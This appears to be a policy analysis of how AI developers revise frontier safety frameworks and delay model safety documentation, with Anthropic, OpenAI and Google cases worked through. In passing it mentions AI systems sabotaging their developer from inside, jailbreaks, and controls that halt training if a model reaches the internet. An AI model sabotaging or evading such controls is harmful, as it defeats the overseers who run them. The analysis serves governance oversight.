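Anthropic kept its number for a similar threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the AI R&D-5 threshold at two years of progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put that pace at about 35-fold a year in effective training compute, so the threshold meant a gain of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35) in one year. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and a model still qualifies if it "could" do this.

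Version 3.0 no longer has the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, which covered automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The closest threshold is now "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it reported that AI R&D-4 was becoming harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6.

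The new threshold isn't clearly harder to reach than the old one, though the change looks bad. It applies as soon as sabotage is plausible, so a model might cross it before it could replace a junior researcher, as the old threshold required. The main duty attached to it also resembles the old one, since Anthropic has to explain the risk from misaligned models and what it is doing about that risk.

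Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both weapons thresholds, which now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold now requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

Zhu notes that revisions to thresholds and triggers repeatedly remove a number. For example, xAI dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty. Removing a number makes a label harder to check, even if the developer intends to apply the same standard. An outsider can dispute whether a model doubled the rate of progress, but would find it much harder to show that a developer was wrong to call an acceleration less than substantial.

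### Dropping a trigger for testing

Anthropic measures a model's improvement in Effective Compute, the increase in training compute that would have produced the same gain. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ran a quick preliminary assessment of each model. A comprehensive assessment was required if the model showed a fourfold gain in Effective Compute over the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

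The trigger was important because it started a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. If it could not, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so unresolved doubt led to a designation.

Version 3.0 has neither the trigger nor this default. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It also publishes a discussion when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. Anthropic announced the new schedule but, as Zhu found, did not mention removing the fourfold trigger.

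Losing the trigger is probably less serious than losing the default. Outsiders could never calculate Effective Compute, which Anthropic called an open research question, and the new reporting schedule is at least as frequent as the old six-month interval. But when the evidence is ambiguous, a company that must prove a model is below the threshold will designate more models than one that only has to state what it believes. Anthropic could still choose to be cautious, but version 3.0 does not require it to treat a model as over the threshold when it is unsure.

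Naver made a comparable change. It had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if a system's performance increased sixfold. It replaced this schedule with separate criteria for context, use case and impact, and explained the change in a press release.

### Covering fewer models

OpenAI added a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework under which models derived from an existing model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This covers models made by distillation, fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material) or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to reduce running costs). OpenAI did not mention the footnote in its twelve-item changelog.

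The exemption makes practical sense for smaller or compressed copies, which are usually weaker than the original. It is more doubtful for fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning is often meant to make a model better at something. The exemption also makes the parent's rule-out more important, because if weak elicitation led OpenAI to place the parent below High by mistake, its descendants could be wrongly placed there too without anyone testing for High capability again. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, but OpenAI decides when to make one.

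Meta also narrowed its scope, without announcing it, to models that exceed the frontier. Anthropic reduced the number of subjects on which it might make a designation. Version 2.2 of its framework had a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, with cyber operations as the only entry. Version 3.0 dropped the list without notice, and none of its four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. The old entry had no fixed safeguards attached, so Anthropic removed the prospect of a cyber designation, not an existing one. Still, the change affects comparisons of companies by their cyber labels, because OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic, under version 3.0, did not.

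### Lightening the consequence

Under version 1.1 of its framework, Meta would not release a High model externally and would work to bring the risk down to moderate. Under version 2, it may deploy such a model if it has "strong additional evidence" that its mitigations withstand adversarial attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The two versions differ less than the phrases "Do not release" and "Deploy with mitigations" suggest. The old version already allowed for reducing a model's risk to moderate, and the new one has a stricter evidence requirement. Zhu therefore codes the change as mixed. In practice, Meta can now rate a model High in testing and still have a clear route to releasing it.

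Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, so the consequence of a label depends on what another company does. OpenAI listed this change in its changelog. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework similarly lets the company consider added risk relative to competitors when making deployment decisions, which version 2.0 did not.

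Anthropic's escape clause, in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, did much the same. The company promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

These clauses can reduce the safeguards that follow a label without making the label itself less likely. An outsider could see a developer make a designation exactly as its framework requires and wrongly assume that the full safeguards had followed.

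### The problem of sign

Raising the threshold, requiring fewer tests or exempting the model makes a designation less likely. Making the consequences of a designation lighter also weakens the policy, but it gives the developer less reason to avoid the label, so it should make a designation more likely. Counting this change as evidence of designation avoidance may therefore get the direction of its effect wrong.

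A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model really has crossed a threshold, and that the developer adds safeguards only if it says so. Then:

expected reduction in risk = chance of designation × reduction that the safeguards achieve

Suppose strict safeguards would remove 90% of the risk, but they are so expensive that the developer makes the designation only 30% of the time. The expected risk reduction is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. If the developer switches to lighter safeguards that remove 50% of the risk, the public is better off only if the chance of designation rises above 54%, because 0.54 × 0.5 is also 27%. If it rises only to 40%, the expected reduction falls to 20%, and the public is worse off even though the developer has become more candid.

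Nobody knows these numbers for any real company. The chance of designation is especially hard to estimate because successful avoidance leaves no designation to count. So nobody can tell from the text of a revision whether a lighter consequence helped or hurt.

Once a framework change makes a designation less burdensome for the developer, withholding it is less suspicious, because the developer has less to gain by avoiding it. Making the designation is also less impressive, and an outsider can learn more from what the developer did afterwards.

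### The problem worked through on Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic has more than once reduced what it must do when a model reaches one of its thresholds. In version 1.0, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the required safety procedures. In version 2.0, it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not implement the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, and impose stronger restrictions if interim measures failed. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

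The change in version 3.0 was larger, and Anthropic announced it. Version 2.2 required at least the ASL-4 security standard for a model that reached AI R&D-5, which would protect its weights from theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 instead lists roughly that level of protection among its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

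The developer's own plan for the same threshold involves substantial work but gives it no reason to stop. The plan includes ambitious security research, centralised logs of the developer's AI development that AI systems analyse for threats, systematic alignment assessments, and Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse.

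Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the most demanding level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

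In the policy itself, it added the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic could also have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, which it had left largely undefined, in a way that was easy to satisfy. Outsiders would have found this harder to notice than a dropped requirement, because judging whether a new security standard is too weak takes expertise. Anthropic considered this option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which counts in its favour.

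The critics' main complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises. He still thought it had broken promises that people had relied on and had made future coordination between companies and governments harder. In the second part of the review, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also reported Peter Wildeford's objection that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead.

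These objections are strong criticisms of the policy but much weaker evidence of designation avoidance. Mowshowitz and Wildeford describe a company that no longer promises to do certain things at the threshold, so the company has less reason to deny having reached that threshold. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare capabilities absent supports the same conclusion.

Anthropic still has some reason to avoid the label, however. A finding that a model is "highly capable" can oblige it to obtain an outside review and, if it is in the lead, to delay. Anthropic itself judges both whether the model is highly capable and whether it is in the lead. If it wanted to avoid a delay, it could conclude that a competitor was close behind, which an outsider would find even harder to check than an understatement of the model's capabilities.

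Overall, version 3.0 probably made Anthropic more likely to admit that a model has crossed its highest research threshold, and less likely to stop when one does. This judgement is tentative because version 3.0 also removed the default towards designation, which on its own makes such an admission less likely.

### The timing test

The timing test measures how close a revision falls to a release that the revised rule would affect. The outsider counts the days between the date the new text took effect and the release or designation, then checks whether the release would trigger the revised rule and whether the revision makes that rule less demanding. A revision that falls close to the release and meets both conditions deserves further scrutiny.

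Anthropic's revision of May 14, 2025 meets all of these criteria. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

The standard concerns theft of a model's weights. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defined these as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The company still had to guard against employees without such access.

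It gave a reason for each threshold that required the standard. For CBRN-3, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights added little to that risk. For AI R&D-4, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

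Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees could obtain the relevant access, or what "systems that process model weights" meant. If the phrase covered most ways of working with the weights, a large share of the technical staff might fall outside the standard. He also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against criminal gangs under this standard, because gangs commonly break in by hacking an employee and using their access.

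Greenblatt disputed the reasons as well. Thieves might want a valuable model for purposes unrelated to weapons, and the stolen model could then spread widely. A model able to automate junior researchers could also help a less careful developer speed up its work. ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, and he thought the most capable of those would be well worth stealing.

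His most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been out of compliance. He asked why it would change the old standard if its defences already met it. But he also listed several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to maintain. A late security review might have revealed a gap, which Anthropic covered until the policy changed. Or Anthropic might not have decided that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 until after the revision, though he hoped this was not the case, because it would have left eight days or less between the decision and the release.

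One respondent to Greenblatt defended the timing, arguing that when a risk is poorly understood in advance, people learn most about it as the decision approaches, and an unbiased company may reasonably conclude then that a lower standard is enough. The respondent accepted that a biased company would produce the same pattern, and saw the difficulty of telling the two apart as a reason to want something better than voluntary policies. Greenblatt answered that outsiders can press for better policies only if they have time to read them. He did not think a late weakening was always wrong, but he wanted companies to treat it as somewhat bad by default, especially without a satisfactory explanation. The respondent was sympathetic and suggested a public comment period before changes take effect.

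Greenblatt has the stronger argument about process. Anthropic explained why the new standard was adequate, but not why it had to change the standard that week. A short comment period would have caused little difficulty if the change was as minor as the company said.

It is harder to show that an upcoming release caused a framework revision. Close timing alone is weak evidence, partly because companies that often release models and revise their frameworks will sometimes do both within a few days by chance. Suppose a company releases a major model every 60 days. A revision on a random date has an 8 in 60 chance, about 13%, of falling within the eight days before a release. If the company makes eight such revisions, a critic who searches the whole history has a chance of 1 − (52/60)⁸, or about 68%, of finding at least one that close to a release.

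The May 2025 case is stronger than that, because the revision changed the standard that Anthropic was about to apply. But the revision could still be innocent. Staff certifying compliance with a standard for the first time will read it more closely than anyone has before, and will find requirements that are unclear or badly chosen. The approaching release would then explain why Anthropic revised the standard and when, whether or not the company could have met the old requirements.

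Anthropic did make the ASL-3 designation, as a precaution, so the narrower standard did not spare it the label. At most, the case shows a company reducing what a designation requires just before making it. That is a legitimate complaint about the company's security, but the case is a poor example of designation avoidance.

### Revisions since the summer of 2026

OpenAI's announced rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would also deserve a closer look under the timing test, since the announcement came two weeks before the Astra designation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for OpenAI's new safeguards, the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or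 crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, and it denied that its new measures were solely a response to the breach.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the rewrite. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on November 18 the company published safeguards for three stages of a model's life (research, internal deployment and external deployment). OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These operating controls do not by themselves change what counts as High or Critical.

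A comparison of the rewritten framework with the April 2025 text should start with the definition of Critical in cybersecurity and the commitment to halt development at that level. OpenAI has now had to operate under both. If it keeps the definition but softens the halt, the next Critical designation would restrict it less and perhaps become more likely. Raising the threshold in the definition would make a designation less likely, and would be much more worrying if a successor to Astra then fell just below the new threshold.

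Anthropic has continued to adjust its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research and the revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

A more recent change affects what Anthropic would lose by making a designation, without changing any threshold. One item in Anthropic's plan for the highest research threshold was to become better at finding jailbreaks internally than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a version of this goal, limited to safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, on October 6, 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. It removed the goal from its roadmap on October 19. Because Anthropic has already done some of the work that a designation would require, it has slightly less to lose by making one. Someone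 who saw only the deletion might mistake it for a weakening.

Two reports from November bear on whether the lighter policy has made Anthropic more candid or less careful. The Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief AI-written summary in Swedish. If a capability finding led to the activation, it would be slight evidence that a developer declares a label more readily when the label imposes fewer obligations. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, it had given up its unconditional commitment to hold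 back in such circumstances. The pause shows that a company may still stop after weakening its promise to do so, but this pause was voluntary, and Anthropic could decide differently with the next model.

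## What does a delay between release and safety documentation show?

Documentation lag is the time between when a model becomes publicly available and when its safety documentation is published. During that time, people can use the model but outsiders cannot check its label. Judging whether a framework revision matters takes some expertise, but a delay looks easier to judge because an outsider needs only two dates.

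However, both dates are open to argument. Depending on the definition, the same model can be three months late or not late at all.

### When the clock starts and stops

Developers usually release a model in stages. Staff use it internally first. It may then go to selected customers, to the public as a "preview" or "experimental" version, to paying subscribers, and finally to everyone as a finished product, a stage the industry calls general availability.

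The best date from which to measure the delay depends on the risk. For the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, the delay should be measured from the start of internal use, but companies seldom publish that date. For misuse, the first day of public access, paid or free, makes most sense, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can buy a subscription. A developer that wants to look punctual will prefer the date of general availability, which comes last and so makes the delay look shortest.

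An analyst can measure the lag from first access to either the first model card of any kind or the first document with results from dangerous-capability tests. The second is better for detecting designation avoidance, because outsiders can't use a card without those results to check a designation or rule-out. The lag is then the date of that document minus the date of first access, and it is negative if the document came first.

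### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted this with the practice of Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a card a week later, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the promises that Google appeared to have broken. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including dangerous-capability evaluations where it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote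 do not set a deadline.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) on April 16, 22 days after the model's release. The company listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework among its pre-release tests but gave no results from them. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

By May 9, Google had added those results to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). It reported that the model had not reached any critical capability level, Google's term for a capability threshold, but had reached an alert threshold for helping people carry out high-impact cyberattacks. Google sets alert thresholds well below capability thresholds to give early warning. In this version, Google also corrected an earlier chart, so it had probably published some of the results between April 16 and May 9. According to Nolan's *British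 lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), a longer report followed in late June.

Google made the model generally available on June 17, 2025, which gives these lags:

| Clock starts | Stops at any model card | Stops at first dangerous-capability results | Stops at the longer report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use (date unpublished) | More than 22 days | More than 22 days | More than three months |
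| First public access, March 25 | 22 days | 23 to 45 days | About three months |
| General availability, June 17 | 62 days early | 39 to 61 days early | About the same time |

The most commonly quoted figure, 22 days, understates Google's delay. At the end of those 22 days, the public still did not know that the model had set off a cyber warning.

Google would use the bottom row of the table. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that a company spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. That report was due when the final version became fully available, so on Google's reading nothing was late.

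This makes the timetable depend on what the company calls a release. Google called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in its April card, then renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" in the May version. Google had good reasons to distinguish the two versions, but an outsider should measure the delay based on what people could do with a model, not on its label. By mid-April, Google was making the March model widely available to American college students.

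In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model. According to Nolan, Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. The reply at least partly answered the request about testers, but it did not answer the requests about the definition of deployment and the timeline for reports.

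### What might explain the delay

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested two explanations at the time. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all of its users.

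The May card gives some support to the first explanation. In it, Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any threshold. A company with that confidence could release the model first and finish the new tests afterwards. But in April Google had listed framework evaluations among its pre-release tests, so the record is ambiguous.

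A delay could also result from a staff shortage, a rushed launch, or a staged release in which the company sincerely regards the preview as part of testing. Safety results often take longer to prepare than benchmark scores because experts have to grade many of the answers by hand and someone has to decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

None of these explanations requires anyone to have avoided a designation, and publishing a model card late would be an odd way to avoid one. A company that meant to rule out a capability on thin evidence would do better to publish the rule-out on release day, when most people are reading about the model's other scores. Google's delay drew months of criticism, which a prompt rule-out might not have drawn.

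A delay is more useful to a company that would rather not know its test results before launch. If the tests finish after release, an alarming score can't delay the release, and withdrawing a product is harder than postponing it. The test dates would help an outsider check for this, but developers usually give only the date of the document.

### Models that never get a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI also promoted it as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose risks the company had tested and found to be below the threshold for withholding release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that threshold.

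Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote that it was released "as an experimental model only". A model can therefore remain experimental until it is retired, without documentation ever being due.

A simple average of the delays leaves out models that have no published card. Suppose a developer has released five models and published cards for four of them after 0, 0, 7 and 22 days, but has published nothing for the fifth in 300 days. The average for the four published cards is 29 ÷ 4, or about 7 days. If the developer published the missing card tomorrow, on day 301, its average would rise to 330 ÷ 5, or 66 days, so it does better on this measure by never publishing the card than by publishing it late.

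A fairer measure is the share of models that have a card by a fixed day. In this example, two of the five models had a card on release day, four had one by day 30, and the fifth still counts as a failure.

Recent releases complicate this. If the company released a sixth model ten days ago, also without a card, nobody can know yet whether it will have one by day 30. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. On each day that a document appears, the analyst multiplies the share of models still undocumented by

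1 − (documents that appeared that day ÷ models undocumented and still under observation just before)

With six models, two cards on release day leave 4/6 undocumented. On day 7, one of the remaining four models gets a card, which lowers the estimate to 4/6 × 3/4, or one half. The newest model has been observed for only 10 days, so it drops out of the calculation on day 10 without being treated as either punctual or late. On day 22, one of the last two models gets a card, so the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25% still undocumented. A model that the developer has said it will never document should stay in the calculation throughout, because no card is expected.

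An analyst also has to compile the list of models from release announcements, because a list taken from a developer's index of cards will miss most of the undocumented models.

### The Deep Think update

Everyone agreed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a new model, but there was a dispute over whether Deep Think was one. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's models use more computation on a hard question and consider several hypotheses before answering.

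Google released what it called a "major upgrade" to its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode on February 12, 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications* (2026). Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that AI Ultra subscribers could use it immediately. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's accompanying *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covers reasoning, mathematics, code, physics and chemistry but has no safety results.

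The watchdog group The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which the group published, says that Google's framework commits it to evaluate an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

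SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model* (2026) reported that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19. This time there was a model card. If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the documentation lagged its release by seven days, but if Deep Think was a new setting on an old model, there was nothing to document and no lag.

Gallagher infers that for those seven days "users appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model". Material Google has since published largely supports this inference. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google's February 19 announcement, describes the model as "the upgraded core intelligence" that made the previous week's breakthroughs possible. *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, a later Google DeepMind page, lists the 84.6% score under the name "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026" and describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

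The scores fit this account as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think. Moving from the old model to the new one therefore accounts for 46 of the 53.5 percentage points that separate Gemini 3 Pro from the upgraded Deep Think. (The comparison between 31.1% and 84.6% is slightly unfair to Google, since it sets a model without the mode against a model with it.)

The update therefore very likely ran on some version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but we don't know whether it was the version Google released a week later. We also don't know the exact date of the safety tests, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives only the month.

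Google's first answer also had a weakness that applied whichever model was running. Google uses alert thresholds to decide whether one model's evaluations can cover later models. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google could no longer rely on that assumption in that area and needed new tests. It ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro for this reason.

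In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz reported that Google corrected its first statement but still held that its framework did not strictly require new evaluations. He found both that position and the delay unacceptable. He also quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who commented when everyone still believed that Deep Think ran on the old model. Brown thought the critics were missing the point, because a model's capability depends on how much computation someone uses to run it. He believed the new mode added little danger, since anyone willing to pay could already have built a system around Gemini 3 Pro that outperformed Deep Think. He wanted developers to measure capability at a stated level of spending, such as $1,000 per question.

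Mowshowitz answered that somebody should have run the tests either way. If outsiders could already match Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro at that strength when it came out. If they could not, Deep Think was an advance and needed its own tests. This seems right, and it means the question is how good the elicitation behind the document was, rather than when the document was published.

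Google had earlier treated Deep Think as something to evaluate separately. In *Gemini 2.5* (May 2025), Google wrote that it was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations before making the mode more widely available. It later published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google might reply that Deep Think had since become an ordinary feature, because the Gemini 3 Pro model card describes it as an optional setting.

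Google later reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any capability threshold. Google ran most of the tests in Deep Think mode, which did considerably worse in cybersecurity than the plain model after accounting for the cost of running it. If those findings are sound, the week's delay did not conceal a designation. The case is better evidence that a developer can delay documentation by calling a release an update, which is one way to avoid designation, than that Google was trying to avoid it.

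### Have the lags shortened?

Google's own releases suggest that they have, and GPT-6 Astra had no lag at all.

| Model | First release outside the company | First safety document | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | Less than a month |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | February 12, 2026 | February 19, 2026, as part of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | 7 days, if it was a new model |
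| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | February 19, 2026, or earlier | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026, with restricted access | October 13, 2026, or earlier | 13 days at most |

Google also reported dangerous-capability results sooner for Gemini 3 Pro. It dated both Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and the separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) to the month of the model's release. Google published its fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro only once that model was generally available. It no longer waits that long, since it published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card while that model was still a preview.

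Two American companies are too few to show a trend across the industry. Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers could have quite different records.

The words "or earlier" are there because Google's index gives only the date of each card's last update. A card last updated on the release date was not late, but a later date gives only an upper limit on the lag. The Gemini 4 Argon card may have been available on release day and revised on October 13, or it may have first appeared on October 13. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the index gives June 27, 2025, which implies a lag of 94 days, but the actual lag was 22 days. The original card survives because other people kept copies, so an outsider who wants to measure lags reliably has to save each card on the day it appears.

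A document published soon after release can also be poor. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro briefly summarizes the model's dangerous-capability results and refers readers to the previous model's report for more detail. Mowshowitz thought this was far better than nothing but still inadequate for a model that might be the most capable available. If critics reward only punctuality, a developer can satisfy them by writing less, and a rule-out based on weak elicitation takes no longer to publish than a sound one.

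### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and they may put all of this in a system card. A model counts as deployed once third parties can use it, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

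These rules would have settled most of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A preview open to the general public is hard to describe as access for evaluation, and the April 16 card had no results to summarise. Large developers also send a state office summaries of their risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months, but they don't have to publish them.

The European Union's Code of Practice is less useful to outsiders. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they place the model on the European market. They may take up to 15 business days longer if they supply an interim report and the office accepts that they are acting in good faith. They have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the code sets no deadline for it. A developer could therefore meet its European deadline while the delay between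 its releases and its public documentation kept growing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it cannot explain the releases in the table. As amended, it closely follows the California law and also links the report to deployment.

California's SB 53 may not be the reason for the shorter lags. Google published its documents for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after the state had enacted the law but before it took effect. The company may have been preparing for the law or responding to the criticism it had received that spring and summer, or it may have become better organised.

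The Deep Think update came six weeks after the law took effect. If the update ran on a new or substantially modified model, the report was due on February 12, a week before the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared. If it was a setting on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google first said, no report was due. California's law sets the deadline, but the developer still makes the first judgement about whether a release is covered.

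## Does the label match the developer's own rules and results?

Once a developer has published a system card, an outsider can check the developer's label against the developer's own rules. The outsider needs the framework in force on the card's date, the test results in the card, and the designation or rule-out the developer based on them. The outsider then checks whether the results support the label as the framework defines it, and whether the developer put in place the safeguards the framework sets for that label.

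This check takes careful reading but no access to the model. A developer can pass one half of it and fail the other. In the best-documented case, OpenAI applied a label that carries burdensome requirements, then argued that one of the main requirements did not apply.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its High label

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software over many steps with little supervision. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, the first launch to get that label. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold, though it had no "definitive evidence" that it did.

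An outsider can follow most of OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that the attackers had always needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It matched each skill with a test. The model had to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, break into web applications with real flaws (the CVE-Bench benchmark), and carry out whole attacks on a simulated network (the Cyber Range).

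OpenAI considered strong results on all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks did not yet represent hardened targets whose defenders might notice and disrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

Its clearest gain was on the Cyber Range, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8. (One success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.) It did no better on the hacking puzzles, and scored 90% on CVE-Bench compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the operational consistency required for High, and CVE-Bench is supposed to measure consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if that test decided the labels, the difference between them rests on about three of 102 attempts.

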